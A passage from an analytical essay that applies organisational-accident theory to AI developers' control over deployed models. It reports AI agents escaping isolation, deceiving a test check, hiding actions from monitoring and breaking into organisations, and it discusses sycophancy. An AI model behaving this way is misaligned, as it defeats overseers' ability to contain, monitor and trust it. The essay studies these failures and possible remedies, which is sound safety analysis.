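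Airlines provide better evidence that people can make a dangerous system safer. Airliners rarely crash despite their place on Perrow's chart, and Leveson and colleagues point to a fall in crashes over time. An accident rate also avoids selection bias because it includes the flights that landed safely.

The crash rate has fallen partly because of engineering, such as devices that warn pilots who come too close to the ground or to other aircraft. Aviation also has institutions that many industries lack. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the regulator and publishes its findings in full, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System collects anonymous reports of mistakes without blaming anyone. We cannot tell from the falling rate how much each of these contributed, and more reliable aircraft would have reduced crashes even if the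 institutions had stayed the same.

Still, the fall in the accident rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system's structure fixes that rate. Either engineers and regulators changed the structure, or institutions learned to manage the same structure better. Either way, people had some control. The 737 MAX crashes show that an industry with a good overall record can lose control of a particular design, though they do not cancel decades of progress.

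### Where each explanation is stronger

The structural explanation better explains why trouble is so common. Flyvbjerg's projects span a century and most of the world's countries, so competition for money, which rewards low estimates, explains their overruns better than a few bad managers could. Structure also explains well the faults caused by interactions nobody foresaw, such as Knight's revival of old code, and the problems that return after the managers have changed, as they did at NASA between *Challenger* and *Columbia*.

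The institutional explanation is stronger at explaining why a particular fault went uncorrected. In most of the failures in the table, someone had useful information in time and someone had the power to decide differently. The repair of HealthCare.gov also supports this explanation, though better management was not the only change.

Production pressure and speed can each support either view of whether organisations control their projects. Airlines already wanted to avoid simulator training, but Boeing chose to write that wish into a contract with Southwest. Knight's staff had almost no chance to intervene once trading began, but the firm could have set an automatic limit months before.

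Researchers could separate the two explanations more clearly by following many organisations that receive similar warnings, including those where nothing goes wrong, and recording what each one does. If organisations that stop to investigate fail far less often than those that carry on under the same pressure, institutions matter a great deal. Similar failure rates would favour Perrow's explanation.

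## Do developers steer the AI systems they deploy?

The common assumption that developers steer their AI systems combines three claims: the developer chooses how the system behaves, can see when it behaves differently, and can correct it before it does harm. One claim can be true while another is false. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI needed only about a day to replace a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it had not chosen the flattery and had taken days to recognise it.

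The answers also depend on who runs the system. A company runs a hosted model on its own computers, and people use it over the internet. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), anyone can download and run the model. An agent acting for a customer usually runs on a hosted model but works with the customer's files, accounts and tools.

| | Does the developer choose the behaviour? | Can it see departures? | Can it correct them in time? |
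|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Roughly | Usually, but often late | It can replace the model but often cannot undo the harm |
| Published weights | Only until publication | Mostly not | No, because it cannot recall the copies |
| Agent acting for a customer | Jointly with the customer | It may see the agent's commands but not their effects | It can stop the agent but may not be able to reverse what it did |

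The developer of a hosted model chooses its rewards and instructions, but these only approximately determine how it behaves. For example, OpenAI rewarded playful language, and its model started mentioning goblins.

Developers have the least control over models whose weights they publish. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, point out that few people can obtain what they need to build a nuclear reactor, whereas many AI models run on ordinary computers. A failure could therefore start anywhere in the world. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. Users gain some of the control that the developer loses. A hospital that downloads a model can test one version and keep using it, and the developer cannot change how that version behaves.

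Developers share control of agents with the firms that use them. Suppose a firm asks an agent to tidy its customer records, and the agent deletes the only copy of a table. The developer trained the agent, but the firm gave it permission to delete. The developer might see the command but not know that the table had no backup, while the firm knows about its backups but not how the agent tends to behave. Either could have prevented the loss, and each might reasonably have expected the other to do so.

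### "Nobody steers" and "the AI steers itself"

When a developer is not fully steering an AI system, often nobody is, including the AI. Before the launch of HealthCare.gov, many people made decisions but no one was in charge of the result. GPT-4o's flattery came from a combination of training rewards, and there is no sign that the model planned it.

To steer itself, an AI would have to meet the same conditions for control as an organisation. OpenAI's agents came close for several days in July 2026, when they found a new route to the internet after OpenAI had closed the first. They were still far from choosing their own purposes, because people had set their tasks.

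Some writers reject explanations that blame the AI system itself. An article on AIhub argues that "autonomous behavior" seems to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible for it. If an agent deletes a company's live systems, people set its permissions, designed its training and approved its use. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) likewise refuses to treat risk as coming "from AI" itself.

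People did make all those decisions, as these critics say, but deciding to train a model is not the same as deciding everything the model goes on to do. Knight Capital's programmers decided to reuse an old flag, but nobody would say they decided to buy $3.5 billion of shares.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If nobody is steering, a company can put someone in charge and give that person the necessary information. If a model works around obstacles, its safeguards also have to withstand a search. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular gap in its isolation. If 1,200 agents search independently, the probability that at least one finds it is

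1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70, or 70 per cent.

If the agents can exchange messages, once one finds a way around a control, all of them can use it. Physical faults such as a corroded pipe don't pose this problem, because they don't involve a search for weaknesses.

### Are AI accidents "normal"?

Several researchers have applied Perrow's theory to AI. Maas (2018) argues in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* that AI systems are complex because nobody can fully trace how they reach a result. He also considers many of them tightly coupled, because systems that trade shares or defend computer networks act faster than people can intervene.

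Bianchi and colleagues agree about the complexity. Older translation programs worked in stages, and engineers could check the output of each, but newer ones use a single neural network, which removes those checkpoints. In 2023, however, they still classed AI as loosely coupled because few products connected one model to another. They expected the coupling to tighten, and it soon did. The newsletter *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* noted that OpenAI had begun to support plug-ins, which link a model to other software. Today's agents are even more tightly coupled because they can run commands on other machines without waiting for a person.

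One way to loosen the coupling is to make the system ask a person before it acts, as Bianchi and colleagues suggest for a car that takes spoken instructions. Maas warns against relying on this, because people who supervise an automatic system tend to trust it and approve its requests by habit. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air defences misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down. He thinks operators' trust in the system contributed. He also fears that the supervisor will mainly be there to take the blame, just as some commentators blamed the pilots for the 737 MAX crashes.

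Both are right about different uses of a confirmation screen. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, its supervisor will see about one harmful request in a five-day week, and by then will probably be approving requests without reading them. The supervisor would pay more attention to two requests a day, both about irreversible actions.

Maas also worried that people would not recognise a near-accident in an AI system, because nobody knows what one looks like. OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, which supports his concern. His claim about speed fits this case less well, because OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first signs and the attack.

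He calls normal accidents in AI inevitable, which is as hard to refute as Perrow's original claim. But his practical advice does not depend on this claim. He recommends limiting an AI system's speed and freedom outside the setting it was built for, and using varied designs so that one fault cannot disable every system at once. He also expects fewer such accidents where people act slowly on an AI's output, as courts do, or where everyone involved wants safe operation, as in health care, but competition weakens both protections.

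### A good model in a bad system

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for preventing harm from AI from Leveson's field of system safety. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people and institutions around the model, so a company that tests only the model can miss dangers elsewhere in the system.

Kroll and colleagues give the example of an American health care model that chose which patients should receive extra help. It used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients had received less costly care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and a more accurate forecast of costs would not have helped. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would produce it.

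Kroll and colleagues conclude that good benchmark scores and an aligned model are necessary for safety but do not establish it. They also think people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and failed to act, which puts them closer to Hopkins than to Perrow. The weakness of their approach is that it can make the model seem like any other component. The differences among OpenAI's agents during the attack suggest that what happens inside the model needs study too.

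### Are AI companies drifting as NASA did?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies have the same four problems that came before earlier disasters:

- Production pressure. Companies compete to release first, so people who want to delay a model have to prove that it is dangerous.
- False assurance from past success. A model passes its tests and causes no disaster, and the company treats this as evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe.
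- Structural secrecy. Safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information, and a worrying result may never reach the people who decide.
- Weak independent oversight. Companies write and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees certified parts of the 737 MAX. Most of the expertise needed to check a model is also inside the companies.

OpenAI's conduct before the attack on Hugging Face fits at least two of these. Employees reportedly heard that tests had to move quickly to meet release dates, and the leaders who restarted the tests did not know about the message board.

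Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". When safety researchers resign or a company rewrites its safety policy, the company may be drifting or it may be learning under difficult conditions, and the full evidence of drift appears only after a disaster. They also acknowledge that engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. Another limit is that AI companies know much more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help while the organisation stays the same, but they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

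It proposes a test in which researchers would compare changes across successive versions of each company's public safety policy with outside events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety, and the limits on dangerous abilities should become clearer or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive.

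The timing of revisions will be hard to interpret. If competitors release an important model every four weeks, every revision will come within four weeks of a release, whatever prompted it. Whether a revision relaxes or tightens the rules is more informative, but a company might relax a rule for a good reason, such as a study showing that a danger was smaller than it had feared. Researchers would need to check what evidence the company gave at the time, and whether it tightened its rules as readily when evidence suggested that a danger was greater than it had thought.

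### When the test shares the designer's mistake

Some accidents result from a belief that experts had good reasons to hold but that proved false. Downer (2019) calls these accidents "epistemic" in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*. They involve neither a strange combination of faults nor a warning that people learned to ignore.

He begins by arguing that a test can reproduce only some of the conditions a system will meet, and any number of others might matter. Engineers use their theory of how the system works to decide which conditions to include. If that theory is wrong, the design and the test can contain the same mistake, in which case the design will pass.

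In 1988 part of the fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 over Hawaii. Imperfect manufacture, the arrangement of the rivets and salty air had combined to fatigue the metal in a way that engineers did not expect. Boeing had pressurised a test section 150,000 times, twice as often as it expected of an aircraft in service, without finding major cracks, but that section was well made and the laboratory was dry.

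Downer interprets the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima similarly. The plant's flood defences worked as designed, but the designers and regulators had relied on the same underestimate of possible earthquakes. He accepts that this example is weaker if scientists had recognised this underestimate by 2011, because the operator could then have rebuilt the defences.

An epistemic accident fails the counterfactual test because nobody had the information that would have justified a different decision. It still teaches people something. The combination of faults at Three Mile Island may never happen again, but a false belief about metal will keep causing accidents until someone corrects it. Downer argues that calculations of a new airliner's reliability cannot work in principle, yet do work in practice for reasons specific to aviation. Engineers have learned from tens of millions of flights and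 have kept new airliners similar enough to old ones for the lessons to apply, whereas a new technology has no such history.

This problem is probably worse for trained models. Boeing's engineers had a theory of metal fatigue that they could write down and correct. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a new reward will change a model, so they depend more on testing. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens in fewer than one conversation in a million. If p is the failure rate, the number of test conversations it needs, n, comes from

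(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p = 3 million,

and none of them may contain the failure. Even then, a failure at that rate would occur 500 times a week if 500 million people each had one conversation. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which is the kind of assumption that failed in Hawaii.

Unlike aluminium, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's agents had read the paper describing their test, and tried to deceive a check they thought the test contained.

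One advantage of hosted models is that their developers gain experience quickly. A fault that affects one conversation in 10 million would appear about 50 times in a week of 500 million conversations, whereas an airline might wait decades for an equally rare fault. But someone has to notice the fault, and the company may replace the model within months. It is unclear how much of the experience would apply to the new model.

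Few of the AI failures described above were epistemic accidents. Testers had doubts about GPT-4o, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet. Anthropic's serving faults come closest, because its engineers reasonably but wrongly believed that they no longer needed an old workaround. Companies have an incentive to call their accidents epistemic, since the label implies that nobody was to blame. Investigators should first check what the company's own staff knew.

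### What is harder with AI, and what is easier

Maas cites an industry average of 15 to 50 mistakes per 1,000 lines of code in ordinary software, but an engineer who finds one can usually rewrite the line. A model has no line of code that makes it flatter people, so the developer has to train it again, which may change something else. New models also come out so quickly that a fault can spread before anyone understands it, as ChatGPT's goblins did.

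However, a company can withdraw a hosted model much faster than it can withdraw an aircraft. US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, whereas OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o update within days. Investigators of AI failures may also have better records. The outside researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face could read the agents' written reasoning, while the Rogers Commission had to ask people what they had been thinking.

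Records help only if they are complete and someone reads them. In a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Can AI companies still stop?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work for safety reasons, which is evidence that developers can stop despite competition.

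OpenAI announced its first slowdown on 18 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes it as a pause in training the most advanced models and a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company's largest planned training run, which it had put on hold, went ahead on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

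In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their isolation, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, with no internet access for the most advanced models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Removing internet access is a stronger measure than monitoring how agents use it, and Leveson would probably prefer removal.

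Reuters reported in late September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

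The training pauses on this list all followed an incident, so they show that the companies can react, but not that they can steer. The cancelled release is better evidence of control, because OpenAI saw a departure from its goal and acted before customers had the model. NASA did not do this with *Challenger*, and neither did OpenAI with GPT-4o. But only a press report describes the decision, and it was easier for OpenAI because it already had another strong model on sale.

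The companies also decided for themselves when to start again. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has corrected every weakness that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. Boeing, by contrast, needed the regulator's permission to return the 737 MAX to service.

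Outsiders mostly hear about the pauses that companies announce, and seldom about proposals to pause that they reject. The public learned of OpenAI's decision to continue on 27 June only because an attack followed. These examples therefore show that a company can stop, but not how often it stops when it should.

### Which remedies would have caught which failures?

The earlier cases offer a rough test of four remedies proposed for AI companies. A safety case, the last in the table, is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose.

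| Remedy | A failure it would probably have caught | A failure it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A safety authority independent of managers with deadlines | *Challenger*: engineers had objected, and the authority could have stopped the launch | Knight Capital: nobody had understood the danger |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | OpenAI's agents: an evaluator who saw the message board could have connected it with the crashed service | Claude in 2025: routine changes caused the faults after release |
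| Incident reporting between companies | Three Mile Island: other plants would have learned from Davis-Besse | *Challenger*: the managers deciding already knew about the damage |
| A safety case before training or release | The 737 MAX: the analysis no longer matched the design | Aloha: the argument would have contained the same false belief |

An independent authority has to stay independent when stopping is expensive, and it needs real power over safety staff, which the office NASA created after *Challenger* lacked. Barkett and colleagues suggest that companies record every safety objection, answer it in writing, and send it to senior people without going through the managers under pressure to release. Under such a rule, the Thiokol engineers' objection would have reached the head of the shuttle programme.

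Evaluators at an AI company would need more than access. Boeing's authorised representatives had access, but Boeing paid them and their concerns never reached the regulator. AI evaluators would need outside funding, the freedom to publish, and the right to return to check whether the company has corrected the flaws they found.

Incident reporting should work best against epistemic accidents, because the same false belief can cause accidents at several companies. But Maas warns that AI companies may be reluctant to share the details of an incident, because they can reveal how a model works. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That helps the organisations affected, but competitors training similar models also need to know what went wrong.

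A safety case requires the developer to prove that it is ready, which reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced. It has to come before training as well as before release, because OpenAI's agents first set up a message board during training. Before training, nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, so the safety case must rest mainly on containment. In July, OpenAI would have had to claim that its agents were isolated, although some of its staff had already seen evidence that they were not.

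Safety cases risk becoming paperwork. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that carry out risk management for its own sake, without reducing any risk. Barkett and colleagues recommend a pre-mortem, which might help. Staff imagine that the project has already failed and work out which decisions could have led to the failure. In a pre-mortem at Knight, someone might have asked what would happen if SMARS kept sending orders.

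Systems as fast as Knight's still need automatic limits, even with all four remedies in place. Developers who publish a model's weights have to do all the checks before publication, because they cannot halt the model afterwards.
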